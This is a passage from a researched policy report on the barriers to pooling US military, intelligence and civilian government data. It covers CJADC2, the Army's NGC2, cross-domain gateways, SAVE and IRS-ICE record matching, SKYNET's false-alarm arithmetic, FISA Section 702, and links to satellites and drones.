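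The office that helps lead CJADC2 has had trouble with coordination. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), its council for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told auditors that closer collaboration could have eased problems they faced during that period.

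### Incompatible formats and closed interfaces

Suppose an Army radar reports an aircraft's position as a distance and a compass bearing, but a Navy ship's software uses latitude and longitude. Software can convert one into the other given the radar's location, its units and the time of the measurement. If the radar's clock is two seconds slow, a jet flying at 250 metres a second will appear 500 metres from its true position. Each conversion is simple once an engineer knows these details, but commanding a whole battle would require linking hundreds of systems.

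A Lockheed Martin executive quoted by The Watch says most American defence systems communicate in about a dozen software languages. He has a commercial interest in the problem because his company sells a product that translates between them, but translating between a dozen languages is feasible.

Closed interfaces are harder to get around. An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data from another. If the API is proprietary, its supplier can restrict who connects and how, so the government might own every record in a database and still need the supplier's help before other software can read them. GAO found that several weapons programmes had not taken full advantage of open designs, partly because the Pentagon gave them too little reason to. Officials in the AI office said they were having success getting CJADC2 suppliers to improve their APIs.

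### Classification and the gateways between networks

Data used to command forces is often highly classified because it shows where troops are or could reveal how an agency obtained it. Records at different classification levels may have to stay on separate networks. An officer working on a secret network cannot search a top secret one, even if it holds a photograph the officer needs.

Data crosses between such networks through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), a partly redacted report by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, defines it as a controlled interface for viewing or moving information between security domains, by hand or automatically. Suppose an analyst on a top secret network spots a launcher in a satellite photograph, and a brigade on a secret network needs to know where it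 is. In simplified form, the transfer might go like this:

1. The analyst's software writes a short message with the type of object, its position and the time. It leaves out the photograph and the name of the satellite.
2. The gateway checks that the message contains only those three fields and that each has a plausible value.
3. It compares the message's classification label with its rules on what may cross.
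4. It scans for malicious code and hidden data.
5. If the message passes, the gateway sends a copy to the secret network and logs the transfer. Otherwise it blocks the message or holds it for a person to review.

A message with three fields could pass through a filter in well under a second. A photograph is harder to check because its sharpness may reveal how good the satellite is. A paragraph of ordinary prose could identify a spy in words that no filter was set up to catch. Suppose 1,000 items arrive each hour and 5% need a human reviewer, who takes five minutes over each. One reviewer can clear only 12 of those 50 items an hour, so the backlog grows by 38 every hour.

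Faster gateways would not remove every delay, because someone has to approve the rules before any message can cross. The military departments can decide how to classify their data, but GAO found that this does not give them authority to arrange its transfer between classification levels. Officials in the commands and services said this caused some of the longest delays in sharing data. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were beyond their remit.

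A language model could prepare releasable versions of reports and shorten the queue. But if it mistakenly leaves in a secret and an enemy reads it, nobody can take it back.

### Allies who share with Washington but not with each other

The label NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars everyone who is not American. Officials told GAO about a secret database that was critical to cooperation between Australia, Britain and the United States but carried this label, so Australia and Britain could not see it. Such labels are difficult to change, even when officials agree that they are too strict. Analysts also have a reason to be cautious, because releasing too much may expose a source, while releasing too little mostly inconveniences somebody else.

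Removing the label does not always solve the problem. In a hypothetical example from GAO, Australia and Japan have each agreed to share data with the United States but not with each other. According to combatant command officials, the Pentagon then cannot put them on the same network, because each could read records that the other had given only to the Americans.

A Japanese radar might detect a submarine's periscope while an Australian patrol aircraft is nearby. An American officer could see the detection on one network and the aircraft on another, but would have to get Japan's permission or find the submarine with an American sensor before passing the detection to the Australians. The submarine might dive in the meantime. The United States cannot fix this by improving its own software, because only Japan can give that permission.

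The difficulty grows as the coalition adds members. If the United States has five partners, it needs five agreements with them, and the partners need another ten among themselves. A single agreement signed by all six countries would avoid this, provided they could settle on the same terms.

In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon was still sharing classified information with allies through many separate bilateral networks. The CJADC2 strategy instead aims to let every approved partner view and act on data from every other partner's command systems.

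The Pentagon hopes to let allies share one network by protecting each record instead of each network. In this approach, called data-centric security, every record carries a tag listing who may open it, and software checks the user's identity at each request. Australia and Japan could then use the same network, but a record tagged for Japan and the United States would be invisible to an Australian user. The American officer would no longer need a second screen, but the Australian crew would still not learn about the submarine until Japan agreed to share the record.

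The Air Force is building a network of this kind, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment, or SABRE, for chat, email, files and calls with allies. The DoD Inspector General reported progress but found three gaps:

- SABRE had no clear standard for what its first usable version must do. The Air Force promised one by August 2025.
- The Pentagon had lacked a standard way to assess the risks of such networks. It approved one in March 2025, during the evaluation.
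- No department-wide standard existed for tagging data on networks shared with allies. Officials agreed to write one.

The last gap matters most for an automated system. If one command tags a record "Japan" and another uses a code the first command's software does not recognise, the software must either block a legitimate user or guess what the code means. The evaluation also found that this way of sharing might not comply with current policy, because the technology had advanced faster than the rules.

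### Budgets and suppliers

The budget conflict that hampered the older command networks still exists. GAO warned that services short of money may put their own capabilities ahead of joint ones. Cheaper software reduces this conflict but doesn't end it. If a connection would cost the Army $10 million and save the Navy $30 million, an Army official with a tight budget has little reason to pay for it. If it would cost $100,000, the Army might pay as a favour.

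Intelligence agencies have different data standards and security rules, and GAO found that they often do not share their data with the wider department. Military users must work within the restrictions those agencies set.

A single company could connect the data held by these separate owners, as Palantir has partly done with Maven, but this can leave the government dependent on a supplier that is costly to leave, a problem known as vendor lock-in. Officials from several organisations raised this concern with GAO after the AI office relied on one contractor's AI software in its experiments. Even if the government can take its records elsewhere, it may have to rebuild the connectors and definitions that make them useful.

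In May 2024, the AI office announced Open DAGIR, a partial answer. It combines shared infrastructure with applications that the government can license from different companies. For example, a company that builds a planning tool would not have to control the data it uses.

### The Army's attempt to pool its data

The Army is testing how far it can pool data with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), NGC2 replaces systems that each handled one function, such as artillery, supplies or airspace. Before firing a howitzer, for instance, a crew needs to know where the target is, whether it has enough shells and whether a friendly helicopter is in the way. With pooled data, one application can check all three.

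GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers and the money the Army requested for each in fiscal 2026:

| Layer | What it provides | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The tools that soldiers use | $215 million |
| Data | A common source of data for those tools | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Storage, computers and cloud services | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Radios and satellite links | $1,742 million |

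The shared data layer accounts for about 4% of the money, while computing and communications account for almost 90%. The Army wants the full system in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule or total cost estimate.

An early version of NGC2 showed the security risks of pooling an army's data. In a memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three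 others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Executive Gov quotes Chiulli's complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Old, separate systems provide some protection because a spy with a password to the supply system learns only about supplies. Once the Army combines its data on supplies, artillery and airspace, the same password may give access to all of it, unless engineers add software rules that restrict access along the old divisions.

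Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such weaknesses. Anduril, the defence company that led the prototype, called it "an outdated snapshot". Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The memo concerned a prototype, and it is much better to find flaws at that stage than in a war.

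The Army's later account answers part of the criticism. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also tested the system's defences. These measures address unsafe applications more directly than they address users' access to records they should not see. A good public test of the second problem would be to give people with different clearances ordinary accounts, ask them to open records they should not see, and publish how often they succeed.

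Congress also had doubts about NGC2. In December 2025 The Washington Times reported that a draft defence bill would withhold half of the programme's development money until Congress had enough proof that it worked. The Army then ran larger trials. In May 2026 Anduril's version ran 40 applications on more than 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The Army declared NGC2 ready to expand after another trial in July, although soldiers had to cool the equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) adds that the soldiers' new drones were not connected to NGC2 at the time.

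In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, which uses Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The Army had tested rival versions from Anduril and Lockheed Martin for nearly a year. On 30 September it awarded Anduril a contract to extend the layer to I Corps, which commands Army divisions across the Pacific. The first stage is worth $162.8 million, and the total could reach $1.8 billion over five years.

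Anduril argued in its announcement that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software. The Army has brought in others. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reports that nine companies will share $93.6 million to build applications. But all those applications will depend on the data layer that Anduril leads. The announcement of a separate Army contract, quoted in Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs $20 Billion Army Award For Enterprise-Wide Counter-Drone Solutions*, calls Lattice both "proprietary" and "open-architecture". Software can be both, since a company can publish the interface that others connect to and keep the code behind it private.

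The Army could measure its dependence on its supplier by asking another company to rebuild the data layer from the Army's own records and documents, then run the same applications on it. The Army could realistically change suppliers if this took a few weeks, but the right to leave would be of little use in a war if it took three years.

NGC2 is good evidence that a single service can pool data from different functions. It is weaker evidence that separate services can pool data with each other, because the Army can order its own units to join but cannot order the Navy to. I Corps will be a harder test, since it has to work with other services and allies.

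### Which barriers software can remove

Most of these barriers are partly accidental, and better software could remove that part. The rest is deliberate, and somebody would have to agree to give it up.

| Barrier | What software can do | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Formats and interfaces | Translate records and offer standard connections | Whether contracts give the government the right to connect |
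| Classification | Check and move routine messages quickly | What may cross, and who takes the blame for a leak |
| Limits on foreign partners | Show each ally only the records meant for it | Whether the country that supplied a record will share it |
| Service budgets | Make each connection cheaper | Who pays when another service benefits |
| Vendor lock-in | Keep data in a form that other products can use | Whether to pay for a working alternative |

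Some of the separation is deliberate, because a database with more users is more likely to be open to a spy. Suppose that in any year one authorised user in 50,000 is a spy. A database with 100 users would then have about a 0.2% chance of being open to at least one spy, and a database with 100,000 users about an 86% chance. Access rules inside a shared system can reduce that risk, but only by restoring some of the separation that pooling the data removed. Some intelligence files are also subject to legal limits that engineers cannot waive.

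The deliberate barriers could therefore remain in place even as agencies bought data software, ran successful exercises and added users. A rule that let one official release another agency's records over its objection would be better evidence that the barriers were weakening. The Pentagon's AI strategy sets a seven-day deadline for justifying a refusal to share data, which is a small step toward such a rule. The number of refusals that senior officials overruled would show whether the deadline had any effect.

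Allies would show that their data was no longer kept apart if they agreed to read each other's records and then closed their bilateral networks. Merging those networks behind a common screen would leave the old permissions in place. Intelligence agencies would show the same change if they let military software search their raw intelligence directly, without waiting for finished reports. It could be just as important if officials let software at the gateways lower the classification of photographs and text without human review.

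Even together, these changes would produce only shared data (level 2), and the owner of a ship or a drone could still refuse an order. The changes would also be easier to reverse than a merger of commands. During a crisis, agencies might agree to open their files for a few weeks. That would be ordinary cooperation if the access ended with the crisis, but it would become a lasting change if nobody withdrew the access.

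## Whether intelligence and surveillance records can be pooled

Several American agencies may hold files on the same person. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has her address, the immigration service has her arrival date, and the NSA may have stored an email she sent to a foreigner it was watching. Anyone who could search all these files at once would learn far more about her than any one agency knows. Since 2025 the Trump administration has connected some of the civilian files, and courts have stopped part of that work. Separate rules govern the intelligence files.

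### Why agencies keep separate files

A secret report can reveal who supplied it. Suppose a spy in a foreign ministry tells the CIA about a sale of missile parts that only four officials knew about. If thousands of American analysts can read the report and one of them leaks it, the ministry has four suspects. Intelligence agencies therefore put such reports in compartments open only to people cleared for that subject.

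The law also separates files, because agencies collect them under different powers. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs much of what intelligence agencies collect abroad and lets them keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States. The government must generally show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Police who want to tap a phone must show a judge probable cause of a crime. If police could search foreign intelligence files freely, they could read messages that no judge would have let them collect.

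The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies can do with ordinary administrative records, such as benefit claims. An agency generally needs a person's written consent before it gives her record to another agency, but there are many exceptions. One allows any "routine use" compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the record. Tax records have stricter protection under a separate law.

### From the 2001 attacks to a shared cloud

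The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed the harm this separation could do. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who became one of the hijackers, had a US visa, but it did not ask for him to be put on a watchlist until August 2001. After the attacks, Congress made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to work together. In 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence and called for an "information sharing environment" for data on terrorism.

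The most ambitious plan was Total Information Awareness, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2002. Its software would search travel, financial, medical and other records for combinations of activities that might reveal a terrorist plot. A group planning a bombing might, for example, rent a van, buy fertiliser and book one-way flights, each of which is innocent by itself. Critics objected that the programme would have to search everyone's records to find a few suspects, and Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. But the law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and parts of the research moved to other agencies.

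Sharing also exposed records to leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a secret military network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department had put the cables there partly because of the push for sharing after 2001, and it cut off the network's access to them after the leak.

Intelligence agencies still moved towards shared computers. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build a cloud for the whole intelligence community. A shared cloud makes it easier to move data between agencies, but each agency controls access to its own data. Agencies that share a cloud can therefore still withhold data from the military, which GAO found they often do.

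### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump told agencies to remove barriers to sharing their files. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) says this will reduce duplicated work and help the government detect fraud. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), says agency heads must give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records for this purpose. Agency heads must also seek data from state programmes that receive federal money.

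The order covers only unclassified records, so it could bring tax and benefits files together but does not open an intelligence compartment to anyone. It also cannot override a law passed by Congress. *H.R. 6749*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would write the order into law. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order has little to do with efficiency and helps the administration deport people at the expense of privacy.

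The administration's best-known project is a rebuilt version of Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which agencies had used since the 1980s to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let officials check many names at once. According to WVIA's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), officials ran tens of millions of voter records through SAVE before a judge blocked it in June 2026.

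A separate "data lake" at the immigration service is closer to a single pooled file. Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that it holds Social Security numbers, biometric data, and tax, employment and medical records. The lawsuit over SAVE will probably not resolve whether the data lake is legal because, according to the State of Texas' *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs dropped their claims about it.

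The IRS also agreed in 2025 to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked for about 1.28 million addresses and received 47,289, fewer than 4%.

### How record matching works

To combine two files, software has to decide which records belong to the same person. A typical method goes like this:

1. Put names, dates and addresses into the same form, so that "3 May 1980" and "05/03/80" agree.
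2. Choose which pairs to compare. Comparing 1.28 million requests with 200 million tax records would take 256 trillion comparisons, so the software might look only at pairs with the same surname.
3. Compare each pair field by field.
4. Give more weight to agreements that are unlikely to be coincidences. The weight of a field is the chance that it agrees for the same person, divided by the chance that it agrees for two different people. If those chances are 97% and 1 in 22,000 for a date of birth, the weight is about 21,000. For sex it is only about 2.
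5. Multiply the weights, if the fields are independent, and accept the pair if the result is above a threshold.
6. Copy the wanted fact, such as an address, from one record to the other.

Lowering the threshold for a match links more records of different people, but raising it misses more true matches. Common names are especially difficult. If a file contained 20,000 women called Maria Garcia, with dates of birth spread evenly over 60 years, each would on average share her exact date of birth with about one of the others.

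An identification number makes it much easier to match records, but somebody can mistype it or use another person's. The IRS relied mainly on such numbers when ICE asked it for addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) says that the IRS released an address if the first name, last name and Social Security number from ICE matched its own records. It did not compare addresses. For the address, ICE only had to enter a five- or nine-digit number in the zip code field, and some of its requests gave "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that fewer than 5% of the addresses it released were for requests in which ICE's address was incomplete or insufficient.

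Software can also match the right person but copy outdated information. For example, an immigrant's Social Security record may still list her as a foreigner after she becomes a citizen. Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* reports that DHS itself warned that errors in Social Security data could produce "incomplete or false results". In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters whom SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder* cites an investigation that found at least 87 false flags in Texas.

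Eighty-seven errors would be few among millions of voters, but the investigation did not count every error. Even if the system is usually right, the error rate among the voters it flags can be high. Suppose a state has a million registered voters, 100 of whom are not citizens. If the system finds all 100 and wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000, it will also flag about 100 citizens, so about half of its flags will be wrong.

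### What the courts have allowed

The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled twice on the IRS agreement. In February 2026 it found the agreement probably lawful, because tax law lets the IRS give a taxpayer's address to criminal investigators who make a proper request. On 8 September it found that the IRS had probably carried out the agreement unlawfully, and kept a lower court's block in place. A proper request must include the taxpayer's address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case, but a single ICE employee had received all the results.

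Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure for sharing IRS taxpayer data with ICE "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure. ICE can still ask about individual suspects, but complying with the law would remove much of the speed that makes pooling attractive.

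On 22 June, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the expanded SAVE system in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). She wrote that Congress had put protections in place decades ago to prevent this kind of centralised database. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) reports that she also found that the agencies knew they were breaking the law.

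The Supreme Court let the system resume on 25 September, by six votes to three. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports that the majority thought the challengers' claims "likely lack merit", because immigration law obliges the government to answer states' questions about voters' citizenship. The ruling is temporary, but it suggests the administration will probably win. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that burdening even a few lawful voters was worse than making the government wait.

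Whether agencies may pool records depends on the law that covers each kind of record, so these rulings establish neither a general right to pool nor a general ban. Tax law specifies in detail who may ask for an address and how, while a 1996 immigration law lets DHS request information much more freely. An administration that wanted one file on everyone would therefore have to win separate court cases over many kinds of records, or persuade Congress to change several laws.

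### SKYNET and false alarms

The NSA's SKYNET programme used software to search a whole population's phone records for a few people. Edward Snowden leaked the NSA slides that describe it, *SKYNET* (2012). Analysts looked for people who used their phones in the same way as al-Qaeda couriers, rather than for one person in two files.

They searched about 55 million "selectors" seen in Pakistan. A selector is an identifier such as a phone number, so one person can have several. The NSA's *SKYNET* slides describe the test roughly as follows:

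1. Analysts measured how each phone behaved, including how much it travelled.
2. They took the phones of seven known couriers, left one out, and trained software to tell the other six from random Pakistani phones.
3. They checked whether the software could pick out the missing courier from 100,000 random selectors, and repeated this for each of the seven.
4. They set the threshold at which the software would find half the couriers and miss the other half.

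At that threshold, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random selectors. At the same rate, a search of all 55 million would produce 99,000 false alarms. The analysts then added more training examples, using phone numbers from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers. The rate fell to 0.008%, which would still mean 4,400 false alarms. The number of false alarms would equal the number of people wrongly flagged only if each selector belonged to a different person.

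Even at the better rate, a flag would be poor evidence against any individual. If 100 of the selectors belonged to couriers, the software would find 50 of them among 4,450 flags, so about one flag in 89 would be correct. The test was also very small. A rate of 0.008% means eight selectors out of 100,000, so one more or fewer would change the estimate for Pakistan by 550. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the software, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

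The software was much better at suggesting whom to examine next. Six of its 100 highest-ranked selectors were already NSA targets, 46 times as many as expected by chance. But the slides also labelled an Al Jazeera reporter a member of a terrorist group, based on his travel. A journalist who goes to meet militants may move in much the same way as their couriers.

The claim that SKYNET killed thousands of people goes beyond the evidence. The slides present preliminary research, and SC Magazine doubted that the software's output led directly to killings. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that nobody outside the agency knows whether the NSA later improved or abandoned the method. The arithmetic still applies to any search for a small number of people in a huge file, but the error rates in the slides do not describe a current system.

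### Surveillance law since June 2026

The main dispute in surveillance law concerns Section 702 of FISA, which let agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. A special court approved the general rules once a year. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too, and officials may later search the collection for the American's name.

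Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the court's last approval, reportedly from March, is valid for a year. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives the approval's end date as 17 March 2027. It also reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

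If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target they want to watch in this way, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 collection covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to Michigan Public (2026), so agencies would probably have to drop most of them. The government says more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on this material. That is a good reason to expect Congress to renew Section 702 in some form, though the figure does not show how much the agencies could have learned by other means.

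*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to renew FISA Section 702 through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority could reform it. Civil liberties groups want officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. As of 18 November, it was undecided whether the defence bill would include a renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

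Rules on searches are of little use if agencies don't record their searches. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that over 99% of the bureau's searches complied with the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* cites press reports of a secret ruling that criticised agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging a search. If those reports are right, the 99% figure may leave out the searches that matter most. The government has not published the ruling, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

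Agencies can also legally buy people's personal information from data brokers without a warrant, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Language models could make such records much easier to search. Anthropic has refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance.

### When a match leads straight to an action

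A pooled file is shared data, level 2 on the five-level scale. An official can use it to find someone's address, but the file does not dispatch officers. A federal court in Massachusetts relied on this difference in February 2026, when it temporarily barred ICE from viewing, copying or acting on the addresses the agency had already received from the IRS.

The difference becomes much smaller when an agency acts on every match without checking it. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to compare claimants' records with employers' and automatically accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these accusations and found that about 93% were wrong. By then the agency had taken some people's wages and tax refunds. A 1988 amendment to the federal Privacy Act guards against this by generally requiring federal agencies to verify a match and let the person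 respond before cutting a benefit.

A chance to respond may not be enough to protect people who are wrongly flagged. Some eligible Texans lost their voter registration because SAVE flagged them as possible noncitizens and they did not answer letters from election officials. People were involved at every stage, but registrations were canceled by default when no reply came, so a lost letter had the same effect as proof of noncitizenship.

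The No Fly List shows how a shared file can work almost like an order. Once federal officials add a name, every airline must turn that passenger away. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student, because her name was on the list. Nine years later, a judge found that an FBI agent had put her there by filling in a form incorrectly.

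The No Fly List only determines who can board a plane. If police, banks and benefit offices also had to act on a single list, whoever controlled it would have great power over the people on it. Controlling the list would not give anyone authority over drones or missiles, but it would let them punish an officer who refused an order, for example by freezing her bank account.

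## Whether one controller could reach satellites, drones and vehicles

Directing thousands of moving machines is harder than distributing a no-fly list, a small file that a government can send to every airport within seconds. A controller has to receive the machines' sensor data, decide what to do, and get orders back to them before the situation changes. Radio links limit how much information arrives and how soon, and an enemy can cut them.

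### How much a distant controller can see

Suppose 1,000 drones each send video at 4 megabits a second, about the rate of an ordinary high-definition stream. Together they need 4 gigabits a second. If software on each drone examines the video and sends only a 200-byte report once a second, giving the type of object detected, its position and the time, the total falls to 1.6 megabits a second, 2,500 times less.

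Even that is more than some important military radios can carry. Aircraft and ships from NATO countries exchange positions and orders over Link 16, a radio network designed to resist jamming. L3Harris' *MIDS-LVT(1) Link 16 Terminal* (2023), the specification sheet for a Link 16 radio for fighters and other aircraft, gives a maximum of 115.2 kilobits a second, or over 1,100 with an upgrade.

| What each drone sends | What 1,000 drones need | Drones per link at 115.2 kilobits a second | Drones per link at 1,100 kilobits a second |
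|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 4,000,000 kilobits a second | None | None |
| A detection every second | 1,600 kilobits a second | 72 | 687 |
| A detection every ten seconds | 160 kilobits a second | 720 | 6,875 |

These sums ignore all other traffic on the network, although shorter messages would help.

A distant controller therefore works mostly from summaries, which may not show whether a launcher is a decoy. It could request a photograph, but a 500-kilobyte picture takes about 35 seconds to send at the slower rate, and one from each of the 1,000 drones would take almost ten hours. Fibre-optic cables and laser links carry far more data, but the slowest link is usually the last one, to a small vehicle with a small antenna and a limited battery.

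### How long an order takes

Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one spot on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes about 0.24 seconds to reach it and come back down. Sending a drone's picture to the controller and a reply to the drone takes two such trips, during which a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 19 metres. Through a satellite 550 kilometres overhead, each trip takes less than 0.004 seconds, and the drone covers about 30 centimetres during the two trips. A chain of low satellites could pass a message to the other side of the world in roughly 0.08 seconds.

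Such delays matter for steering a drone around a tree, but hardly at all for deciding which of 50 drones should fly to a village.

Incomplete networks add much longer delays. The Space Development Agency (SDA), which builds low-orbit satellites for the Pentagon, began launching test satellites in 2023. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), recordings from these satellites took multiple days to reach the ground because the satellites were not yet networked and had only two ground stations.

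### What satellites can follow

Ordinary satellite cameras cannot see through cloud or in the dark. Radar satellites can, but their images are harder to interpret. Signals satellites can locate a radio transmitter only while it is transmitting.

A satellite in low orbit can also observe a given area for only about ten minutes, according to GAO. If a truck drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the next satellite arrives 90 minutes later, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 25,000 square kilometres. A ten-minute gap would shrink the circle to about 300 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but a truck can also stop under a bridge. Watching it continuously would take many satellites, each passing the target to the next.

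Following a truck by radar from orbit is also difficult because the satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second. The whole landscape appears to move, and software has to pick out a truck travelling at only about 17 metres a second. In 2023 the U.S. Air Force retired its last E-8 JSTARS, an aircraft built to track ground vehicles by radar. The Pentagon wants satellites to take over much of that work but has published little about how well they do it.

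More is public about missiles, which are easier to detect because they are hot. SDA's tracking satellites are supposed to work like this:

1. An infrared sensor records heat against the background of the Earth.
2. A computer on the satellite filters out clutter, such as unwanted signals from the background.
3. It turns what remains into a two-dimensional track, with the missile's position, motion and brightness.
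4. The satellite sends the track to the ground, and sends the raw images only when the link has room.
5. Software on the ground combines tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional one.

Like the drones, the satellites send a summary first. An SDA official told GAO that the test satellites had followed a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight. Operators had to tell those satellites when to look, but the next group, Tranche 1, is supposed to detect launches on its own. Pentagon testing officials doubted that the sensors could pick out dim targets from low orbit. SDA replied that its contractors had demonstrated this several times for a range of targets.

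### Joining the satellites

The Space Development Agency plans a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites, connected by lasers, which carry more data than radio. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the agency will have to keep replacing them.

As of July 2025, only two of the four companies that built the test satellites, SpaceX and York, had shown that satellites from different makers could connect by laser. Both had bought their laser terminals from the same supplier, so the result was weak evidence that different designs would work together. The ground systems were also hard to connect, and representatives of General Dynamics, which had to join them, compared the problem to contractors building railway tracks that did not line up.

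GAO and the Pentagon disagree about how much the tests proved. GAO had advised SDA to demonstrate a minimum laser capability before investing in more satellites. The Pentagon said SDA had done so, but GAO replied that SDA had lowered the minimum.

In March 2026 SDA's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said the agency had not yet established a network among the Tranche 1 satellites and had paused launches to correct problems (Breaking Defense, 2026). *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026) reported that by August checks on the newest satellites were going much faster. A launch in October brought the total to 84 of a planned 154. *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* (ExecutiveGov) says the satellites also carry Link 16 and should begin providing military services in 2027. These launches show that SDA can build satellites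 in quantity, but they don't show that the lasers work across the whole network.

The Pentagon is building a second network. SpaceX has a $2.29 billion contract for the Space Data Network Backbone, which the government will own and control. The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Fast-Tracks Space Data Network Backbone* (2026) reports that the Air Force expects the network to serve some regions in 2026 and the whole world in 2027. SDA has given SpaceX a separate $9.92 million contract to study whether the two networks can connect, according to a Russian-language report, *SpaceX изучит интеграцию лазерной связи в военные спутники США* (2026). Conway's law would predict separate networks here, since two different offices ordered them.

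### Golden Dome's command software

Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, is the most ambitious American attempt to direct many kinds of machine at once. It would connect satellites, radars and interceptors that different services bought separately. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, calls the command software a "glue layer". He wants to demonstrate a first capability by 2028 and reach the intended design by 2035, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*.

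GovConWire reports that the software is supposed to let officers control radars, sensors and missile batteries across services. That would be shared tasking, level 4 on the five-level scale. Anduril and Palantir are among the nine companies building it.

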